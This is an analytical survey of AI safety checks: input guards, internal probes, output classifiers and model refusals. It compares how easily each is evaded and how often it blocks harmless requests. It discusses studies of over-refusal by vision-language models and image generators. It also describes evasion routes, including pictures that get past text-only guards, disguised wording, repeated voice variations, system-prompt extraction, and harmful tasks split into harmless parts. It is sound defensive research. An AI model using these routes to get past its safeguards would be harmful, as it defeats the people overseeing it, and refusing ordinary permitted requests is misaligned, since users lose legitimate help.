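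The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was far too much for a real product. A second version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computation than the generator alone. With the classifiers, the system blocked more than 95 per cent of artificial attacks, compared with 14 per cent without them. But people spent the thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the evidence that skilled people could not break the system comes from a different version than the evidence that ordinary users would tolerate it.

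Only part of the improvement came from the output classifier. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, 14 per cent of attacks succeeded against safety training alone. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier removed three-quarters of what was left, but these figures don't show how well it would have worked without the input classifier. A redesigned system followed in 2026.

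### Asking whether the answer would be harmful

Output checks may also reduce over-refusal. In *Safe Responses Matter* (July 2026), Li and Zhan argue that input guards block too much because they don't take into account how the model would have responded. A model may refuse a harmful request, or respond with a warning and some legal information, and neither does any harm. In their data, 2,194 harmful inputs led to 578 refusals, 269 warnings and 1,347 harmful answers. A perfect input guard would block all 2,194 inputs, although 39 per cent of the responses were safe.

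Their guard, OutGuard, reads the generator's internal vectors like a probe, but it reads them at the tokens of the answer and learns from labels that describe the answer. Five language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and their majority decided the label. Because most words in a harmful answer are innocuous, the classifier has to learn which ones matter. For the vector h_i at token i, it computes a weight

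a_i ∝ exp( w·( tanh(V h_i) ⊙ σ(U h_i) ) )

where w, V and U are learned, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the weights add up to 1. It then classifies the weighted average z = Σ a_i h_i. Extra terms in the training loss concentrate the weights on a few tokens and separate those tokens from the rest. Li and Zhan train one classifier for each layer, keep those that do well on validation data, and let them vote.

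The procedure uses the vectors of every token in the answer, so in practice it checks a finished answer before release, although the paper describes it as detecting harm before the answer is complete. The decision takes 0.2 seconds on average, and the classifiers add 1.4 gigabytes of memory.

The table gives results in per cent for LLaVA-1.6. "Missed" means harmful answers that the guard let through, and "blocked" means safe answers that it stopped. The familiar data resemble the training examples, while the new data come from other collections. Li and Zhan used only the prompts labelled safe in XSTest, a text dataset, and generated a matching picture for each. These prompts are harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to avoid drowning in unpaid bills.

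| | Familiar: missed | Familiar: blocked | New: missed | New: blocked | XSTest: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 6.3 | 70.6 | 15.4 | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| LoD | 0.3 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| LoD, retrained | 9.5 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 27.9 | 70.8 |
| ProGuard | 18.7 | 64.8 | 19.1 | 68.4 | 77.6 |
| OutGuard | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 20.8 | 58.4 |

The two rows for LoD, an existing probe, show that the share of safe answers it blocked fell from 63 to 11 per cent when Li and Zhan retrained it on their own examples with labels for the answers. Most of OutGuard's improvement over the original LoD therefore came from the training data and labels, and its more elaborate design accounts for the smaller drop from 11 to 7.5 per cent. ProGuard, which Li and Zhan list as a check on the finished output, blocked 65 per cent of safe answers, so access to the answer evidently isn't enough if the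 guard hasn't learned to base its verdict on it.

The other guards' high figures are not as bad as they look. Of the 1,347 safe answers in the full data, 847 were refusals or warnings in response to harmful requests. If the test portion has the same mix, a guard that blocked every harmful request and no ordinary questions would score 63 per cent in the second column, almost exactly what LoD scored. The user loses very little when the guard's refusal replaces the model's, but may lose more when the guard blocks a warning, since a warning can contain useful advice.

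The XSTest results measure over-refusal more fairly because Li and Zhan kept only the harmless questions. OutGuard did best on these too, but it still blocked 58 per cent of them, and 63 per cent when it guarded the newer Qwen3.5. Li and Zhan have a good argument about what a guard should measure, but OutGuard is too strict for general use.

### Answers that look harmless on their own

A filter that receives only the words "put them right on top" cannot determine whether the advice is dangerous, because that depends on the request. A user can create the same ambiguity deliberately by setting up a code with the model.

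*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter must forbid every output or none if it receives only the text and has no information about which codes the user knows. The proof assumes that a forbidden answer y is still forbidden after the model encodes it as g(y), as long as the user can decode it. For any innocent-looking text x, there is some code under which x = g(y), so the filter can never rule out that x is a forbidden answer in code.

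The proof is valid but relies on strong assumptions. The model has to apply the code accurately, and the user needs a code that happens to turn this particular answer into innocent text. A user who doesn't already know the answer would normally have to use a general-purpose cipher, and the result would often look enciphered. The researchers acknowledge that the proof does not cover a filter that also reads the input.

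That exception is the usual reply to the objection. If the filter judges the request and the answer together, it can connect "them" with hands and "on top" with the fire. Anthropic adopted this approach in the 2026 redesign. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the figure for the new design is based on only two vulnerabilities. However, a filter that reads the request may block a safe answer because the request was harmful, which is the mistake Li and Zhan set out to correct. Training the filter on labels for the answer, as they did, should help.

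### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Context from a single exchange doesn't help if the harm is spread over several. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can each have ordinary uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. If e₁ to e_n are the permitted answers and S is the way to combine them, the harmful whole is

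w = S(e₁, …, e_n)

A filter can approve every e correctly and still fail to prevent w because it never receives the other parts or S, so better classification of single answers would not solve this. Even if a filter permitted only two different outputs, a model that followed the necessary instructions could leak a forbidden answer through it one bit at a time.

How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. The user has to know S, or learn it from the model, and recognise which parts to request. Permitting the letters of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret recipe, because only a person who knows the recipe can put the letters in order. The argument is most worrying when users have enough expertise to break a task into parts but not enough to complete each one.

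A long task also gives an imperfect filter more chances to interfere. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume a 95 per cent chance of success at each step with an unprotected model. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gets partial detail, which has a 50 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success at each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, an attacker is about 36,000 times as likely to succeed with the unprotected model, or (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, though the paper reports 100,000. Both figures exaggerate the protection, since real attackers can repeat a failed step or ask again, and the calculation doesn't apply to parts that the filter correctly classifies as harmless.

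Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of computer security, limiting what untrusted users can access and monitoring what they do over time. OpenAI already does some of this. For biological risks, it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse in conversations with its image generator. The output monitor's verdicts are one of the signals they use, and OpenAI suspends some accounts. It can also degrade its voice service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

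Reviewing a whole account can link requests that no single check would, but it usually happens after the user has received at least some of the parts. It can also fail when someone divides the requests among several accounts, or between a commercial service and an open model on their own computer, because each operator then has a history that may look ordinary.

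## Which placement is hardest to evade?

An attacker can evade a check by splitting a harmful task across several requests. Within a single request, a check can miss harm for three reasons. The content may never reach the check, as when a text classifier guards a model that also accepts images, and this requires wider coverage. The check may receive the content but misjudge it, which requires better judgement. Or someone who knows how the check works may have shaped the content to pass, which requires a design that still works after attackers have studied it. An attack success rate combines all three failures, so an operator can't tell from the rate alone what to fix.

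### Content that never reaches the check

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, isolated the effect of coverage. They sent each of 100 plainly worded harmful requests once as ordinary text and once as a picture of the same words, legible and accompanied only by a neutral placeholder in the text field. They tested three guards: WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which accept only text, and GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts text and images. They then repeated the test with two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one chosen because it sounds harmful. The table shows how many requests out of 100 each guard blocked.

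| | Harmful: text | Harmful: picture | Harmless but alarming: text | Harmless but alarming: picture | Ordinary harmless: text | Ordinary harmless: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 99 | 76 | 81 | 14 | 11 |

The text-only guards passed all 300 pictures. The researchers call this blindness rather than inaccuracy, and the harmless requests help show why. Zero blocks on harmful requests alone could also mean that the guards found the pictures hard to judge. An inaccurate guard's verdicts would still vary with the content, and it would probably block a few pictures, rightly or wrongly. WildGuard blocked harmful text requests at a rate 87 percentage points higher than ordinary harmless ones, but for pictures the difference was zero. These guards can't accept pictures, so the test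 software dropped each picture before calling them, and better training on harmful text would not have helped.

GuardReasoner-VL did not succeed by blocking every image, since it passed 89 of the 100 ordinary harmless pictures. But it blocked most of the harmless pictures that were alarming, so full coverage did not make it reliable at distinguishing harmful pictures from harmless ones.

How much the gap matters depends on the generator. With no guard, Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the harmful requests, and only 6 per cent of the pictures led to harmful output. Pixtral-12B was much more compliant, with an attack success rate for pictures of 60 per cent without a guard, 59 with WildGuard, 61 with Llama Guard 3 and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL. The text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, therefore gave Pixtral no protection against requests that they easily blocked as text.

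The developers of these guards disclose which inputs the guards cover. It would be a mistake to put one in front of a multimodal model and assume that it screens everything the model receives. A system that transcribes pictures before screening them would not have the same gap.

### Who produced the refusal

An operator can easily overlook a gap in a guard's coverage because the generator's own refusals hide it. When 100 requests arrived as pictures, InternVL3-8B refused all of them with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with either text-only guard. These totals are close even though GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while InternVL3-8B itself produced all 91 with either text-only guard.

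Zhang, Guan and colleagues found a simple way to separate the two. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed sentence and never passes the request to the generator. An evaluator can count exact copies of that sentence as guard blocks, B, and then use a judge model to count the generator's refusals, M, among the remaining responses. No request can fall into both groups, so the guard's share of the refusals is

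share = B / (B + M)

The method works on stored responses, so researchers could apply it to experiments they have already run.

The researchers calculated this share for WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral. When the request was in the picture, the share was 0 per cent. When the request was disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the generators refused another 34 to 44, so the share was 41 to 45 per cent. In a third setting, the generators received the disguised text but the guard received the plain request behind it. The guard then blocked 98, the generators refused about one, and the share was 99 per cent.

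The third setting can occur only in an evaluation, where test sets often store the original request next to the disguised one. In a deployed product, a guard that had the plain request would face no disguise. WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when it received what an attacker would send. The largest apparent benefit in the study, 63 points, came from ECSO, a defence that re-examines an answer if the request included an image. Under realistic conditions, that benefit shrank to 3 points. The study also examined the code of four other test programs and one benchmark. It found data formats that make it easy to give a guard the plain request by mistake, but no published results that this mistake had distorted.

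The share measures which component refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. On plain text requests, WildGuard's share was 100 per cent with both generators. The guard lowered the attack success rate by 45 points for Pixtral but by only 5 for InternVL3, which would have refused most of the requests anyway. An operator therefore needs both the share and a test without the guard. The main result looks solid because the researchers registered their predictions before testing them on 20 new combinations of guard, generator and input, and a repeat of the disguised-text experiment gave nearly the same counts.

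### Content the check misjudges

A text-only guard can catch harmful pictures it would otherwise miss if it is given a transcript of them. In *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by largely the same group, the vision-language model wrote the transcripts, and the guards went from blocking none of the harmful pictures to blocking 67 to 90 per cent. The share of harmless pictures they blocked also rose, by 9 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and about 70 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

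Most of the harmful requests that still get through do so because guards misjudge them. The guards in the study blocked 97 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests but only 43 per cent of the same requests in one disguised text format, even though they received every word both times. Llama Guard 3 was the exception. It blocked 94 per cent in both cases, but its false positive rate rose from 10 to 61 per cent in the disguised format, so it seems to have been reacting partly to the format.

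Attackers can also choose whichever method works on a given request, and average rates conceal this. *Blind, Not Weak* counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of eleven known methods succeeds:

A = (1/n) Σ_b max_a s(a, b)

Here n is the number of requests, and s(a, b) is 1 if method a obtains harmful output for request b and 0 otherwise. With the best single guard in front of Qwen2.5-VL, the average method succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, but at least one method succeeded for 66 per cent of requests. Having WildGuard judge both the transcript and a plain restatement of each request lowered that 66 per cent to 43 per cent, the lowest rate for any guard given such a restatement. However, the system then refused 83 per cent of a difficult set of harmless requests.

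Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that an input guard can have full coverage and still be easy to evade. They did not test internal probes or output filters, so their results do not show whether another placement would have done better on the same requests.

### An input guard and a prompt compared on speech

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares two placements using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, converted into speech and played to ten open models. One defence is VoiceShield, an input guard built on the speech recogniser Whisper. The other is a defensive system prompt, which relies on the generator to refuse. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, with refusals of harmless requests in the last row.

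| | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Altered wording, mean of three methods | 23.9 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Altered voice, best of 20 attempts | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Altered signal, best of 20 attempts | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Reported average | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The reported average gives the plain request the same weight as each of the five attack methods. Without the plain request, the averages are 28.0, 19.0 and 7.7 per cent, so the ranking is the same.

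The guard did very well against the most explicit of the altered wordings, where the attack success rate fell from 17.6 to 0.4 per cent. It did almost nothing against changes of voice. Coverage was not the problem there, because the guard received the whole recording. One likely reason is that the attacker had 20 attempts and needed only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

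1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

which is about the rate in the table. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a check that rarely fails on a single recording can fail often against someone who keeps trying. Persistence has a price, since the 20 attempts took about 75 seconds per request compared with 3 seconds for a plain one. An operator might also notice a user who repeats the same request in many voices.

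The prompt was much stricter than the guard, which may explain why it looks much harder to evade. Compared with no defence, the guard lowered the average attack success rate by 8 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 14, while the prompt lowered attack success by 18 and raised those refusals by 29. Both defences therefore lowered attack success by about 0.6 points for each point they added to refusals of harmless requests, so a guard with a lower threshold might have matched the prompt's average attack success rate.

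The results for altered voices are better evidence for leaving the decision to the generator, because the guard's extra refusals improved its score by less than 2 points there. All the harmful requests came from a text benchmark and a speech synthesiser, so the test did not cover harm that lies in the sound itself. Feng and colleagues also did not test AudioGuard, internal probes, output filters or commercial voice assistants.

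### Attackers who study the check

An attacker who knows how a check works can search for content that passes it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that internal probes are harder to evade this way than external filters. An external filter uses only inputs and outputs, which the attacker also has, while a probe uses activations that users of a closed model never receive.

That advantage shrinks if the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model and practise attacks against their own probe. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested text prompts optimised against an internal detector. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the attack lowered the detector's score and weakened the defence. In a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state, the detector still flagged all 100 attack prompts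 and the attack success rate stayed at 1 per cent. The test was small, but it shows that reading activations is not enough to make a check robust.

A better defence would make evasion interfere with the attack itself. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, describe a check called FlowGuard that may have this property. It does not read activations. It obtains the model's probabilities for the first word of the reply three times: from the text alone (P_t), from the image alone with a neutral question (P_v), and from both together (P_b). One of its four measures is

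D(P_b ‖ P_t) = Σ_y P_b(y) log( P_b(y) / P_t(y) )

where y runs over the possible first tokens. The value is large when the image makes the model favour words that were unlikely from the text alone. The other three measures compare P_b with P_v, compare P_t with P_v, and test whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain. FlowGuard learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 harmless pairs of images and questions, and flags anything unusual.

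FlowGuard learns only from harmless examples, so it does not depend on a list of known attacks. It lowered attack success rates from over 90 per cent to below 15 per cent on attacks it had not encountered. Yeon and colleagues argue that an attack disrupts the normal agreement between the model's predictions from the text, the image and both together. If so, an attacker might find it hard to restore that agreement without weakening the attack. But these results don't show how well FlowGuard would work against someone who had studied it in order to evade it.

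In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared several placements on one text system. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, and had another AI system try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the responses. An input check that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier had a serious leak in round 39. Defences that relied on instructions to the model lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. An output filter that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts.

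This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers detected leaks by searching responses for the secrets and other exact text from the prompt, and the filter blocked responses on nearly the same basis. Both could have missed a secret conveyed in altered form. Some of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which the paper recommends for testing such defences. The experiment does show that no argument can change how a fixed rule classifies a response. But such a rule, like fingerprint matching, requires a list of what to block, and nobody can list every harmful answer in advance.

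Anthropic's bounty programme tested a more general output classifier against attackers who could revise their methods. The results are better evidence that output classifiers can withstand determined attackers, but an input classifier was running at the same time, so they don't isolate the output classifier's effect.

### Can any efficient filter catch every harmful prompt?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) uses cryptography to prove that for some models, no efficient external filter can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one.

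The filter in the main theorem can query the model during training. Once deployed, it must run much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals, and must let nearly all harmless prompts through. According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the filter cannot distinguish the two sources.

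The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These let a sender lock a message quickly, while opening it takes a fixed amount of work that extra computers cannot speed up. A standard puzzle requires the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Anyone else is thought to need t squarings, one after another. In the proof, the harmful instruction is locked inside a prompt that resembles harmless text. The model has time for t steps and the filter does not.

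Two further theorems cover stronger filters, whose computation can grow as fast as any polynomial in the size of the problem. One assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that the model and the attacker share a secret key. The other assumes public-key encryption, and the model has a public key that anyone can use, including the filter. Both theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

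The theorem about output filters also assumes time-lock puzzles. Unlike the earlier proof by Glukhov and colleagues, it covers filters that read the prompt as well as the answer, even if they run for longer than the model. But it also assumes harm that the filter cannot recognise in any feasible time, even with the full answer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. A sexual picture of a real person is usually much easier to judge.

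The theorems prove that models exist for which filters fail. The researchers designed the model in their main proof to decode hidden instructions, and they concede that it is contrived. The theorems give no miss rate for ordinary models, so a filter could stop 99 per cent of real attacks without contradicting them. The main theorem does not cover an input filter with as much computing power as the generator, and none of the theorems covers internal probes or the generator's own refusals, though this isn't evidence that probes or refusals work. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. This is right if safety means a guarantee for every possible model, but it doesn't mean that filters are of little use.

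In practice, a filter is at risk whenever the generator can interpret something the filter can't. The simplest case is a text-only guard in front of a model that reads images, which an attacker can exploit without cryptography.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in existing text models. As they allowed filters more queries, the rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model. However, they used keywords both to decide which outputs were harmful and to guide several of the filters. The plateau may therefore reflect these crude tools more than a general limit on filtering.

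### What an evader has to control

An evader needs to control only the request to get past an input check, and they already do. They can change its wording, medium or sound, and if the request is blocked, they know at once to try something else. This makes the input the easiest placement to probe by trial and error, except where the check looks for a known file and the evader needs that exact material.

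Evading a probe is harder, because the evader has to change the generator's activations enough to avoid the flag while the generator still understands the request well enough to carry it out. Without access to the weights, the evader can do this only indirectly. The generator's own refusal has no comparable gap in coverage, since the generator has received anything it can act on. But the evader has to change only one decision, whether to refuse, and the experiments with blank pictures and requests for locations showed that features unrelated to harm can change it.

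An output filter is probably the hardest placement to evade when the harm is recognisable in the finished text, picture or sound, especially if the filter also receives the request. The evader doesn't write the output, so they have to make the generator produce an answer that is useful to them but looks harmless to the filter. This advantage largely disappears when the answer is encoded or is one harmless part of a larger plan.

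This ranking is based more on reasoning than on direct comparison. No published experiment appears to have tested an input guard, a probe, trained refusal and an output filter on the same multimodal model against attackers who adapt to each. Deep and colleagues came closest, but they tested only secrets in text and did not include a probe. There seems to be no such comparison of even two placements for generated pictures, speech or video. A fair test would set every check to block the same share of harmless requests, then give attackers the same knowledge and number of attempts. Without those conditions, a lower attack success rate may only mean that the check was stricter or the attacker gave up sooner.

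## Which placement blocks the most harmless requests?

An operator can usually make a check harder to evade by lowering its threshold, but the check then blocks more harmless requests. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate can mean that the check flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose users upload a million images, of which 100 are prohibited, and an input classifier has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate. It flags 90 of the prohibited images and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or just under 1 per cent. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need 28 hours to find the 90.

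If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies the same classifier to a million images each time and changes only π.

| Prohibited images per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
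| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |

A classifier that is nearly useless for automatically judging ordinary uploads can therefore be very good on traffic that is already suspicious, such as images that other users have reported. Another check can also identify the suspicious images. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined only the 10,089 flagged images, and its errors were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would flag 81 of the 90 prohibited images and about 100 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to 45 per cent, but the second classifier would miss nine prohibited images that the first had caught.

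### When any check can block

In that example the system blocks an image only if both classifiers flag it. Many products do the opposite and let any check block alone. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, for instance, OpenAI stops generation if its monitor finds a violation in any of the text or images going in, and withholds the picture if the monitor finds one in what comes out. A harmless request has to pass every check. With k checks whose errors are unrelated, the false positive rate of the whole stack is

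F = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_k)

Four checks that each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless images together block 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent, which is roughly 39,400 of the million uploads. If each check has 90 per cent recall, the stack catches nearly all of the 100 prohibited images, but precision drops to a quarter of 1 per cent. To bring the stack's false-positive rate back to 1 per cent, the operator would have to lower each check's rate to about 0.25 per cent, and each would lose some recall. Teams that tune their checks separately can easily overlook this, because every check meets its own target.

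In practice, the checks' errors overlap. If all four checks wrongly blocked the same harmless images, the total blocked would stay at 1 per cent, and if they never blocked the same one, it would be 4 per cent. Overlap therefore reduces wrongful blocking, but overlap among misses makes a stack of checks worse at catching harm.

### A classifier for child abuse images

Error rates from real traffic are scarce, especially for child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for such images along with the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for any classifier of its kind. ROOST makes free moderation software and built the classifier into it at launch.

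OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a held-out set of images, and online, on images that users had uploaded, where it compared the classifier with its existing tool. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags were about twice as likely to be correct. The second result follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52 per cent as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. It also follows that at least about 48 per cent of the old tool's flags were wrong. These figures aren't enough to calculate either tool's precision.

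The online comparison is more useful to an operator than precision on a held-out set because it uses real traffic, but it cannot count the abusive images that both tools missed.

Results also varied between partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because a ban is a different standard from a reviewer's confirmation, fal counted only high-confidence flags, and abusive material may be more common on one service than on the other. For the same reasons, a third company could not use either figure to predict its own results.

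The card also breaks recall down by age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, a Tech Policy Press assessment, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the largest gap they found was by race. The main detection signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. If the test set resembles real material, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

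These errors are misses, so they harm children rather than the people who upload harmless pictures. They matter here because an operator that judged the classifier only by how many flags it avoided could raise the threshold and widen the gap without noticing.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also point out that other developers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better. Camille François, a co-author, belongs to ROOST, so the assessment isn't entirely independent, but they discuss the disparity frankly.

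### Describing a picture with dangerous words in it

A generator can make the same kind of mistake as a classifier by refusing a harmless task because the material looks dangerous. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested 18 vision-language models for this in *DUAL-Bench*. They turned 1,200 harmful instructions into pictures of text and made a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful terms, so that a question about making a bomb might become one about making a cake. The request was always "Describe the image", never to follow the instruction in it.

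The benchmark scores a reply as a direct answer or a refusal. It separately records safe completions, which describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating harmful details. The table shows the results as percentages for six of the models.

| | Harmless text: refused | Harmful text: refused | Harmful text: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
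| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's main finding is that even the best model, GPT-5-Nano, gave a safe completion only 12.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because most of GPT-5-Nano's other replies were direct answers. Reading out a question that the user can already see does limited harm, though Ren, Nakov and Naseem disagree because they think transcribing harmful text spreads it. They accept that a user may have a good reason to ask, such as helping someone whose message mentions self-harm.

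The refusal column seems to include the safe completions, since the human baseline scored 100 per cent on both and no model has more safe completions than refusals. If it does, only about 2 per cent of GPT-5-Nano's replies were unhelpful refusals, compared with 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's. This gap is the study's best evidence that over-refusal depends on how a developer trains a model. It also suggests that OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped refusing this task by 2025.

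Some of the refusals came from confusion about what the user wanted. In one case GPT-4.1 treated the harmless words in the picture as its instructions, and the judge scored the result as a refusal. Small changes to the picture also affected how the models responded. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70 to 82 per cent, and translating the text into Chinese lowered GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 86 to 62 per cent. All the pictures were plain renderings of text, so the results may not carry over to photographs or memes.

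### Over-refusal in image generation

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. They also wrote a harmful counterpart for nearly every prompt. They ran 1,800 of the harmless prompts through four image generators, testing DALL-E 3 both through its programming interface (API) and on the ChatGPT website. The table shows refusal rates in per cent.

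| | FLUX1.1-Pro | DALL-E 3, website | DALL-E 3, API | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: violence | 86.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 32.5 |
| Harmless: sexual content | 62.0 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| Harmless: personal privacy | 14.5 | 88.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 |
| Harmless: copyright | 3.0 | 47.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless: all nine categories | 35.9 | 51.7 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| Harmful: all nine categories | 54.6 | 76.3 | 57.2 | 48.6 |

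Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, and the differences between topics are more informative than the averages. FLUX1.1-Pro, which they describe as relying on a check of the finished picture, blocked most of the harmless prompts about violence and very few about copyright. It refused only 10 per cent of the harmful prompts about personal privacy, presumably because a picture that invades someone's privacy can look like any other picture. DALL-E 3, which used text and image filters together, refused 88 per cent of the harmless privacy prompts on the website, where the researchers suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules.

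Stable Diffusion 3.5, the fourth generator, also had only an output check. It refused 2 per cent of the harmless prompts and 3 per cent of the harmful ones. Knowing that a system checks its outputs therefore barely helps you predict how often it blocks harmless requests.

All of these generators are now old, and newer ones differ just as much. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", that don't mention the race, religion or other attribute that a stereotype would supply. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3 per cent. These figures don't show which check blocked the requests, and technical faults may account for some of the missing images.

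An image generator can have a low rate of wrongful blocking simply because it blocks very little. *FVH-Bench* (2026) asked eleven generators for pictures that do not look shocking but would help someone carry out a harmful plan. On average, they refused 2.45 per cent of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4 per cent, and Nano Banana 2 refused 3 per cent. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but Nano Banana 2 withheld pictures of ordinary scenes about seven times as often as pictures designed for misuse, which suggests that its checks respond more to sensitive subjects than to danger.

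### What sets off each kind of check

Image editing lets researchers separate a system's reaction to the picture from its reaction to the words. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, three asked the system to hide sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that each system blocked.

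| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 Mini | Qwen, hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral edit | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Safe picture, hide content | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe picture, hide content | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Unsafe picture, neutral edit | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Safe picture, harmful edit | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe picture, harmful edit | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

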